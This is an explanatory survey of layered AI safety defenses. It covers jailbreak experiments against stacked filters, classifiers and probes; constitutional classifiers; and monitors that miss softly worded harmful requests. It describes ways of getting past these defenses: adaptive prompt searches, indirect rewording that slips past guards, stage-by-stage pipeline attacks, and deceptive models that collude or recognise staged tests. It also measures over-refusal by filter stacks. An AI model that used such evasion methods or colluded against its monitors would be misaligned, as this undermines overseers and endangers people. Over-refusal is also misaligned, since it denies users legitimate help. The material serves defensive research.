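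Their design records most text as a person's claim, not as a fact. The model should then treat the goals people express as evidence to explain instead of drives to imitate. Training rewards it for fitting a fixed body of data and never for what happens after someone acts on its predictions. Before the system releases an answer, the model estimates how much releasing it would raise the risk of harm, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

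A dangerous model would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that this pattern is rare among the models training could start from, and that training does not directly reward it. Under these and other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model.

The proof covers goals that emerge inside the model. It does not cover misuse by people, which also concerned Dung and Mai, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The entry for capability jumps should therefore remain at least a question mark.

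Bengio and colleagues also argue that the constraints that make the model accurate discourage coordinated deception. If so, the model can be made safer without making it less accurate. But they give only requirements for the system that would separate claims from facts, not a finished algorithm, so the size of the safety tax is still unknown.

### Monitoring, testing and other missing layers

Dung and Mai limited their analysis to training and design. They left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, but noted that these are promising additional layers because they work so differently. The online magazine Foom reported in its coverage of the preprint that AI companies' safety techniques do not satisfy the principle of defense in depth. The analysis does not support a claim that broad, because companies also use filters, monitors and access limits, none of which are in the table.

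Some safety layers outside the seven methods could complement them. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that Scientist AI and controls on the wider system could complement each other. A model may correctly predict that a software patch will do damage, but the prediction prevents the damage only if another control can stop the patch.

Other safety layers may share the alignment methods' weaknesses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that training, runtime guardrails and verification all leave important failure modes open. In its example, developers train a model not to attack software, then ask it to build a secure chat application. The model recognizes a previously unknown flaw in a widely used cryptographic library and avoids the affected function with an unusual workaround, which may reveal where the flaw is. Training does not prevent this leak because the model has not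 attacked anything, and a monitor that looks for attacks would miss it because the code looks like careful programming.

The difficulty of judging work could also affect more than the table shows. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. If AI systems take over this research, they may make systematic errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. A monitor produced by this research could then miss the same problems as the training it was supposed to check.

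### An opponent who can make failures coincide

A reader of Foom's article raised a more basic objection, that studying whether failures are correlated is pointless if an intelligent opponent can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The author accepted the criticism.

OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an opponent can probe every layer and attack each at its weakest point. Additional weak layers barely hinder an opponent above a certain level of skill. State hackers who know of flaws that the software's makers have not discovered can get past any number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs. Against such an opponent, OscarD would prefer one very strong layer.

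Dung and Mai do consider intelligent opponents, since deception and collusion are two of their seven conditions. But they assess each condition separately, and an opponent can link them. Deceptive models have a reason to collude if that keeps people from finding them out. In the calculation above, adding debate to representation engineering lowers the chance of failure from 19% to 13%. If deceptive models always collude, early deception defeats both methods, and the chance of failure stays at 19% even with debate.

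The objection is therefore a good reason to measure correlation under attack, but not to disregard correlation. An opponent still needs a plan that gets past every layer, which is harder to find when the layers detect different things. OscarD agrees that less correlated layers can be very useful even if each has only a small chance of stopping an attack. A layer that fails to stop an attack may still delay it, increase the resources it requires, or alert the defenders.

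*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, offers the best reply when the opponent is the model itself. The essay recommends about half a dozen largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model, including inspecting its internal activity, trying to provoke bad behavior, and monitoring it after release. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without revealing it in its internal activity or written reasoning, and tell real opportunities from staged ones while people regularly checked samples of its work. The essay predicts that no model at roughly the level of a human expert could do all of this, but does not extend that prediction to systems that reason about AI safety much better than people do.

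Repeated use can also weaken the checks. Each time they catch a misaligned model, the developer changes the training and tries again, and may eventually select a model that evades them. Suppose the checks together miss 1% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If 80% of training attempts produce an aligned model, the first model to pass has a 0.25% chance of being misaligned. If only 1% do, the developer needs about 50 attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model is about as likely to be misaligned as aligned.

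For these reasons, the essay recommends testing the checks in combination. A team that knows about every check builds a deliberately misaligned model and tries to get it past all of them to take a harmful action in a staged setting. If the team succeeds, it has found a joint failure that separate tests could have missed. If it fails, that is weaker evidence of safety than a success would be of danger, because the team can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

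## Seven filters around one language model under attack

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards against misuse of a language model, first one at a time and then together, and compared what got through.

### The safeguards and the attacks

The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023 with weak safety training. It was chosen for this weakness, because safeguards that almost never fail give no information about whether they fail together. The second target, Llama-2-7b-chat, is equally small and old but refuses far more readily.

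The seven safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks prompts containing text that the target model finds improbable
- an anomaly filter, which looks for odd surface features in a prompt without using any model
- an early probe and a middle probe, which read the target's internal activity at different depths
- a guard model, which classifies both the prompt and the answer
- a priming prompt, which is a fixed instruction that makes the target more inclined to refuse
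- an aggregator, which garbles several copies of the prompt, collects the target's answers and returns one of the majority type (refusal or compliance).

In the full stack, an attack fails if any one safeguard blocks it. The priming prompt and the aggregator change how the target responds but don't block anything themselves.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful aims from a public benchmark. For each aim, automated searches used information about the defense to look for a prompt that would get a harmful answer. The long search tried a median of 720 prompts per aim, and the short search, which works differently, tried 24. Each search ran three times against every safeguard, for 300 attempts. The last column of the table covers 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful aims.

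| Safeguard | Long search succeeds | Short search succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model helped a great deal against the long search, the aggregator helped a little, and the other five made no measurable difference. Some of those five had done well in easier tests. The middle probe blocked 89% of harmful requests in their original wording but none of the prompts the long search found. The likelihood filter stopped every prompt in an older, fixed attack but none from the long search.

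### Three ways to count joint failures

"These two safeguards fail together" can mean three things, which Alotaibi and Ahmed measured separately:

- **Same aims:** an attacker who faces each safeguard alone can achieve the same harmful aims against both, possibly with different prompts.
- **Same prompts:** a single prompt gets past both safeguards. The formula for residual harm applies to this case.
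- **Assembled stack:** an attacker who faces the whole stack finds a prompt that gets past all of it.

Suppose filter A blocks odd wording, filter B blocks harmful subject matter, and an attacker has ten aims. The attacker achieves aims 1 to 6 against A alone by wording prompts plainly, and the same six against B alone by disguising the wording. The two filters are vulnerable on exactly the same aims, so their correlation by that measure is 1.

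But B blocks all the plain prompts and A blocks all the disguised ones, so the filters never fail on the same prompt. Neither result shows what happens when the attacker faces both filters and looks for prompts that are disguised but not odd. Such prompts may exist for all six aims or for none. If the search involves luck, the attacker may achieve an aim that both earlier searches missed.

### Correlation with no safeguard present

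The long search involves chance, and some aims are easier than others. To separate these effects from those of the safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search repeatedly against the undefended target and recorded which aims succeeded each time. The average correlation between pairs of runs was 0.620, even though there was no safeguard to cause it.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, the correlation between the aims that succeeded ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Only five pairs exceeded the baseline of 0.620, by at most 0.026, so these high correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. The three estimates behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide.

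Most of the correlation came from the difficulty of the aims, the mechanism Eckhardt and Lee described for computer programs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each aim succeeded against the undefended target, the average correlation among these pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The drop was 48% with the short search and 34% on Llama-2, so its size depends on the attack and the target.

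The correlation between the safeguards was no higher than the search produces by itself, so the researchers could not attribute it to any particular pair of safeguards. This does not show that the safeguards are independent, because independent safeguards would have a correlation near zero.

The experiment was also unlikely to find such a pair. Most of the safeguards stopped almost nothing, so attacking them was close to attacking the undefended model again, and the correlations between them mainly reflect the target model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether safeguards that work would miss the same attacks.

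The pairs that include the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110, close to what independent failures would produce. For the guard model and the likelihood filter, however, the low correlation reflects unequal miss rates rather than different weaknesses. When one safeguard fails on 3% of aims and another on 72%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.11. This pair reached that ceiling, so practically every aim achievable against the guard model was also achievable against the filter.

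Sending every safeguard the same 800 prompts, collected from all the long searches in one run, produced another misleading number. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked anything. The anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786.

On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts it received, but almost the same attacks succeeded as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965), because nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcome much more often. A block rate can therefore greatly overstate how much harm a safeguard prevents, and Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the undefended model on the same prompts.

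Without an adaptive attacker, some pairs of safety measures are close to independent. Yang (2026) found this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* for a rule-based filter and a language model that judges an agent's actions.

The Llama-2 results also show how fragile these comparisons are. The long search succeeded on only about 15% of aims on that model, and the three baseline estimates were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, no pair exceeded the baseline, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. The third run lowered the baseline so much that eight pairs exceeded it.

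### A different search changes which safeguard works

The guard model let through 19% of attempts by the short search but 3% by the long search, which tried 30 times as many prompts. The long search's prompts looked to the guard model like attempts to get around a safeguard, while the short search's looked harmless.

The guard model made little difference to the short search. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of this search's attempts failed against the guard model, but 78% also failed against the undefended target. The priming prompt showed the opposite pattern, cutting the short search's success rate from 22% to 7% but doing nothing against the long search.

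A real attacker could try both searches. With no safeguard, at least one of them succeeded in 76% of attempts. Used alone, the guard model reduced that to 21%, averting 55 percentage points of harm, while the priming prompt left it at 76%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test this pair against both searches. If each safeguard kept its effect, the long search would succeed at most 3% of the time and the short search at most 7%, so at least one would succeed in no more than about 10% of attempts. Together, the safeguards would lower the success rate by 66 points, 11 more than the sum of their separate effects, so they would be complements. A search designed to beat both might do better than this estimate assumes. The priming prompt also makes the model refuse 39% of harmless requests.

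A safeguard's effect also depends on the model it protects. On prompts that the long search had found while attacking the aggregator, the aggregator cut the attack success rate from 74% to 60% on Vicuna. On Llama-2, it appeared to raise the rate from 42% to 53%, though this difference could be due to chance. Garbling a prompt is meant to disrupt the attack, but it may also make the model less likely to refuse, and the aggregator returns a harmful answer if most of the garbled copies get one.

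### What gets past the assembled stack

With all seven safeguards in place, the long search succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts on Vicuna, compared with 9 against the guard model alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. Because the guard model accounted for nearly all of the protection, Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the other six safeguards together without it. The search succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the aggregator alone, the strongest of the six.

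Together, the six averted 17 points of harm. Their separate effects add up to about 10, so they are complements by the definitions based on harm averted. A surplus is plausible because the attacker has to get past all six at once. But each success rate is only accurate to within about 5 points, so the surplus may be due to chance.

A developer might estimate the stack's failure rate without attacking it, by counting the aims that succeeded against every one of the six safeguards when each was tested alone. That method predicts 47%, which is ten points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and the method underestimated each pair's failure rate by 7 to 9 points. No pair did measurably better than the stronger of its two safeguards alone.

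They attribute these gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the search may explain much of them. Two runs against the undefended target each succeed on 74% of aims, with a correlation of 0.620. The share of aims that succeed in both runs is

0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%.

This is 7 points below the success rate of either run, even though no safeguards were present to interact. So luck alone could account for most or all of the gap for the pairs. Either way, developers should attack the assembled stack, because combining results from separate tests underestimates how many attacks get through.

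On Llama-2, the long search never got past the full stack in 300 attempts. Without the guard model, it succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the safeguards' separate results. The priming prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the other five safeguards added no measurable protection.

### How false refusals accumulate

When any safeguard can block a request, a harmless request gets an answer only if all of them allow it. If n safeguards each refuse a share f of harmless requests independently, the stack refuses

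1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If their mistakes are independent, seven safeguards that each refuse 1% of harmless requests together refuse 6.8%, and seven that each refuse 5% refuse 30%. The total is lower if they tend to refuse the same requests. Correlated safeguards therefore block fewer harmful requests together, but also fewer harmless ones. A safeguard that works very differently from the others may catch more attacks, but may also refuse harmless requests that the rest would allow.

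Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards on 100 harmless requests, both separately and together. Based on the separate refusal rates, at least one safeguard would refuse 81% of the requests if refusals were independent. The actual figure was 60%, because the safeguards partly agreed on what to refuse. When combined, however, they refused 83% of the requests. These were the 60 that at least one safeguard had refused alone, plus 23 that none had.

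These extra refusals cannot be due to luck in the search, because the harmless requests involved no search and the gap was the same in all three runs. The priming prompt and the aggregator change how the target behaves, which changes what the other safeguards check, so the proof that two filters cannot conflict does not apply here.

The guard model alone let through 3.0% of the long search's attempts and refused 26% of harmless requests. Adding the other six safeguards cut the share of attempts that got through to 2.3% at best, a change that may not be real, and raised refusals of harmless requests to 83%. Few developers would accept that many refusals. If we count lost service, the other six safeguards conflict with the guard model once it is in place.

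Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these figures suggest, because their requests resemble harmful ones less often. But a low refusal rate on ordinary requests does not guarantee a low rate on sensitive ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the probes, the likelihood filter and the anomaly filter to block 1% of general instructions. At that setting, the middle probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests. The full stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from another benchmark.

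### Layered systems in production

Anthropic has reported far lower refusal rates for its own layered filters. For the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues trained language models on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to block. One checked users' inputs and another checked the protected model's outputs.

Later testing exposed a weakness in this division of labor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that spread a harmful request across an innocent-looking input, or produced an answer whose meaning was clear only alongside the question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Then, in two stages, they built versions that use less compute.

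Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table counts a bypass as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute use is relative to the original design.

| System | Serious bypasses | Attack queries | Computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
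| Input classifier and output classifier | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the clearest result. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found few serious bypasses. If the first and last systems were equally robust, testers would find at most one of the 14 bypasses in the last system about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the bounties and questions changed between tests. Even so, about 1,700 hours of attacks on the last system produced no method of getting all eight questions answered in that much detail.

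Cunningham and colleagues compare the last system's refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. Their rebuilt version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement is much smaller in a like-for-like comparison. The last system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

This system avoids accumulating false refusals by combining its layers differently. A probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier, and the system decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the probe could block exchanges by itself at the same setting, the system would refuse more than a hundred times as many. But the classifier never checks a harmful exchange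 that the probe misses, so the threshold for sending exchanges to the classifier has to be low.

The two layers also seem to have different weaknesses. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with a small classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the small classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers' scores. But the recorded attacks could not be adapted to the probe, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle probe went from catching 89% of harmful requests to none when a search could adapt to it. The live attacks on the finished system are better evidence because testers could adjust to the whole system.

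*STACK* (McKenzie et al., 2025) describes how outside researchers defeated layered pipelines by breaking them one stage at a time. The strength of deployed safeguards varies widely. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organization FAR.AI reported testing four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300.

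Fable 5's safeguards had recently changed. Anthropic protects the model with access controls, safety training, classifiers and analysis of past usage. Soon after the model's release in June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks that method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company says the method only got the model to do routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do.

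Anthropic sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Blocked requests go to a less capable model instead of going unanswered, so users lose less when a harmless request is blocked.

Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. It then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A developer can always reduce false refusals by making a filter less strict, but retraining can reduce them without letting more harm through. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no miss rates from before and after the change. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in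 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

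## Request monitors and a model trained to refuse

In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated attacks, a probe mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a similar overlap without an attacker, by varying how bluntly harmful requests were worded.

### What a monitor adds to refusals

Refusal training and a monitor that screens requests guard against the same harm. Blocking a request the model would have refused prevents no additional harm, so the relevant measure is the monitor's recall (the share of harmful requests it flags) on requests the model would answer.

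Let a be the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Let h_ref be the monitor's recall on requests the model refuses, and h_ans its recall on those it answers. Alone, the monitor blocks

(1 − a)·h_ref + a·h_ans

of all harmful requests, which is what the usual benchmarks report. Added to the model's refusals, it averts only a·h_ans.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. One monitor catches exactly those 90, so it adds nothing. Another catches only 30, but they include 8 of the 10 that the model would answer, so it removes four-fifths of the remaining harm. On a benchmark that tests each monitor alone, the first would score three times as high as the second.

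A monitor can still add some value by catching a request that the model refuses. The catch may expose a user who keeps trying, which matters if the company bans such users. Refusal is also partly random, so a model may answer a request on the second attempt after declining it on the first. Karne accounted for this by sending each request eight times and counting it as answered if the model complied at least once.

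### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without softening. The original wording served as one of the three, and a language model wrote the other two. That model and a second one checked that all three were requests for the same thing.

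Two people checked a sample of 100. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of cases, and they usually agreed on which version was indirect. They put all three versions in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, so the contrast between the indirect version and the other two is much better supported than the contrast between direct and blunt.

The target was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. It answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer form.

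Karne tested whether the softer requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344 requests, both rated at least one answer harmful. Human raters judged nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

### What the monitors caught

Karne tested seven monitors that see only the request. Four are guard models, and the other three read Gemma's internal activity. Two of these are probes, and the third, Latent Guard, compares the activity a request produces with averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat requests.

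| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged, if the model refuses | Indirect requests flagged, if the model answers | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
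| Latent Guard | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

The monitors caught indirect requests that the model refuses 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as indirect requests that it answers. A developer who tested only with blunt requests would rank gpt-oss-safeguard last of the seven monitors, although it missed the fewest of the 344 requests.

Qwen3Guard flags 40% of indirect requests by itself, but adds only 14 percentage points to the share the model already refuses. Llama Guard 3 flags 15% and adds 2 points. Putting the table's rates into the formula for two filters gives a failure correlation between model and monitor of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for the guard models and 0.4 to 0.5 for the three internal monitors. Reading the model's own activity makes a monitor more likely to fail when the model does.

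Severity could explain part of the gap, if the model answers milder requests and monitors flag more serious ones. Karne therefore compared requests within eight categories of harm, and in every category the guard models taken together still caught refused requests more often than answered ones. Severity can't explain why every monitor flagged the same requests less often when they were worded more softly.

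The pattern held for a second target model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The best guard model missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen answered only when they were softened. But these counts depend heavily on which chats are taken to represent ordinary traffic. When Karne set the thresholds on a different collection of chats, the best monitor missed 258 of Gemma's 344 requests instead of 153.

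### Why stacking monitors hardly helped

Karne tested whether a second monitor would catch what the first one misses, trying all 21 pairs and blocking a request if either monitor flagged it. With each monitor at its own 1% setting, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless traffic, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when loosened to the same rate.

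To keep a pair within 1%, both thresholds have to be stricter. At 0.5% each, WildGuard alone misses 221 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard 238. If their misses were independent, the two would both miss

221 × 238 / 344 ≈ 153,

which is no better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone at 1%. Some of their false alarms coincide, so the actual thresholds could be slightly looser, and at those thresholds independence predicts 149. The pair actually missed 163.

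In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent. Karne concludes that stacked monitors share a single blind spot. But the excess was never more than 23 requests, and for the best pair, the stricter thresholds would have cancelled nearly all of the gain from pairing even without this excess. The blind spot shows up mainly in the monitors' individual miss rates, which the prediction already takes into account. Each monitor misses a large share of these 344 requests because they are the ones whose soft wording got past the model.

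Stacking all seven monitors within the 1% false-alarm limit left 184 requests unflagged, more than the best single monitor did. Dividing the false alarms unequally among the monitors might work better. Averaging two monitors' scores, instead of letting either one block a request, helped only one pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which then missed 133 requests. For the other 20 pairs, averaging was no better than using gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

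### A shared response to blunt wording

Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors all treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. One piece of evidence is Gemma's internal activity along the direction that separates known harmful requests from harmless ones. Measured in standard deviations among ordinary chats, blunt requests that the model refused averaged 4.9, and indirect requests that it answered averaged 1.2. Latent Guard flags requests that score above 2.1 on this measure, so it misses most of the indirect requests that the model answers. The equivalent measure inside Qwen3Guard also fell as the wording became less explicit.

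A more direct test changed the guard model's internal activity without changing the text. Karne computed the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activity from the indirect version of a request to the blunt one. Adding that shift to the guard's activity on indirect requests that Gemma had answered made the guard process them as if they were blunt.

| What was added to the activity | Flagged after half the shift | Flagged after the full shift |
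|---|---|---|
| Shift from indirect to blunt | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the harm direction removed | 57% | 85% |
| The same shift, computed from harmless requests | 70% | 96% |
| A random change of equal size | 28% | 26% |

The unmodified guard flagged 26%. The third row is the most informative, because a shift learned entirely from harmless text cannot carry information about harmful intent. Length probably doesn't explain the pattern across wordings, since the direct versions were the shortest but monitors flagged them at a rate between those of the other two. The experiment covered one intervention on one guard model, and Karne presents the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof.

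Independent work also found this gap but complicates the explanation for it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 open-weight models on 2,248 reworded requests. Llama Guard 3 was 4.2 times as likely to catch a request the models refused as one they answered. For monitors that read a model's internal activity just before it replies, the ratio was between 4.1 and 6.4.

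They then looked at requests that one model refuses and another answers. A monitor that responds only to wording should rank these requests the same way whichever model's activity it reads. Monitors that read the activity at the end of the request nearly did so, while those that read it just before the reply followed each model's own decision. So soft wording explains the misses of the first kind of monitor, as Karne proposed, but the second kind misses requests that the model fails to refuse, because it detects whether the model is about to refuse.

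Much of the apparent gain from adding Latent Guard to a model's own refusals comes from replies that were already safe. The typical model in the study refused 32% of the harmful requests. At the same rate of false alarms, Latent Guard caught 23% when it read the end of the request and 44% when it read the activity just before the reply, so the later reading looks like the better detector. It flagged 18% of the harmful requests counted as answered, which would add about 12 points to the model's refusals. But Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer whenever it lacked a standard refusal phrase, and in a check of 135 such replies, only 13 gave harmful help. A monitor that copies the model's decision also can't catch a request the model is fully willing to answer.

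### Retraining a guard on what the model misses

If soft wording causes the shared failures, a guard model that ignores wording should fail on different requests than the model trained to refuse. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard with 450 of the requests and kept 197 for testing. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary traffic, so any extra false alarms appear only in tests with unusual harmless requests, such as those that contain a violent word ("kill" for stopping a computer program).

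| Requests used in training | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with a violent word flagged | Average recall on 24 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful ones in their original wording, ordinary harmless ones | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful ones in three wordings, ordinary harmless ones | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
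| Harmful and harmless ones in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless ones with violent words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The third row has the highest recall, but the guard had learned a new shortcut. Only the harmful requests in its training data were worded indirectly, so it began to flag indirectly worded harmless requests too. Rewriting harmless requests in the same three ways removed most of that problem and kept recall at 89%. In the last row, Karne also penalized the guard for changing its scores on harmless requests, and false alarms on violent words fell by half, though they were still twelve times as common as before any retraining.

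A more common way to reduce false alarms is to add "hard negatives", harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from a public benchmark to the training data in the fourth row. False alarms on violent words barely fell, and average recall on the 24 other tests dropped from 55% to 44%, which erased the gain. When Karne added the same requests to the training data in the second row, the guard caught only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers. The benchmark's requests are indirect, touch on harmful subjects and are all labeled "safe", so the guard learned to treat requests in that style as safe.

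The retrained guard blocks far more of the requests that Gemma would answer than the original guard does. Gemma alone answers 105 of the 197 test requests (53%) in their indirect form. That falls to 41% with the original guard in front of it and to 6% with the retrained guard from the fourth row. A guard can also improve on a benchmark by catching more requests that the model already refuses, but that would not reduce the 41%.

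It is less certain how much of this carries over to real traffic. The same AI model wrote the softened requests for training and testing, so they probably share a style. The other 24 tests give a more cautious estimate, with average recall rising by 11 points instead of 65. An operator may also want a false-alarm rate far below 1%. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic, the original guard catches none of the indirect requests that Gemma answers, and the guard from the fourth row catches 47%.

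The same training had much the same effect on Llama Guard 3. Its recall on answered requests rose from 5% to 91%, but it then flagged 30% of harmless requests that contained violent words. The extra training data described in the last row reduced that share to 13%. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) proposes a related method, which trains a guard to give the same verdict on different paraphrases of a model's response.

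Karne's requests were all single messages in English. They also leave out some of the most serious subjects, because the AI model that rewrote them refused 29 requests, mostly about biology. Nobody searched for prompts that would defeat the retrained guard, and an adaptive attacker might find another style that both the guard and the main model miss. Retraining the main model also changes which requests it answers, so the developer needs to measure the guard's recall on those requests again each time.

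### Reading the answer as well as the request

All seven of Karne's monitors judged the request before the model replied. A harmful answer may be explicit even when the request is worded softly, so a monitor that reads both can use evidence missing from the request.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares the two approaches on 41,944 exchanges with seven models. At least 93% of the replies to requests labeled malicious were safe, so a monitor that blocked every such request would mostly stop harmless exchanges. The study scores guard models from 0 to 1 on how many harmful exchanges they find and how many of their flags are correct. Guards that read the reply scored up to 0.885, while those that read only the request scored between 0.05 and 0.51. Guards reached 85–95% of their full score after about a third of the reply, so a system could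 often stop a harmful answer partway through.

Access to the answer might also help explain why combining monitors worked better for Cunningham and colleagues than for Karne. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe and a small classifier that both read the whole exchange, and together these stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone at the same refusal rate. Training both on the same narrow subject, weapons of mass destruction, could also be part of the reason.

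A monitor that can see the reply may still judge only the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that nearly every harmful reply in typical training data is harmful from its first word, so a monitor can score well without using the reply. Such a monitor would again be vulnerable to soft wording in the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* tests for this by pairing the same request with one safe and one unsafe reply, which a monitor can tell apart only by using the reply.

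## Training-data filtering combined with circuit breaking in open-weight models

A monitor that reads requests or replies protects a model only while the developer runs it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run a private copy without a monitor. A developer can release filters with the weights, but users can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer also can't ban a user or withdraw a bad version. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively, the company restored the previous version. It can't do that for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

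Users can also retrain a downloaded model, and they have made thousands of versions specifically to disable safeguards. Someone who steals private weights can do the same. In both cases, the only safeguards left are those built into the weights, and they have to withstand retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two such safeguards, data filtering and circuit breaking, could compensate for each other's weaknesses.

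### What each safeguard does to a model

Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and changed only the data. The filter targeted biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. It searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, and the strict version dropped any document that contained two or more of them. That removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

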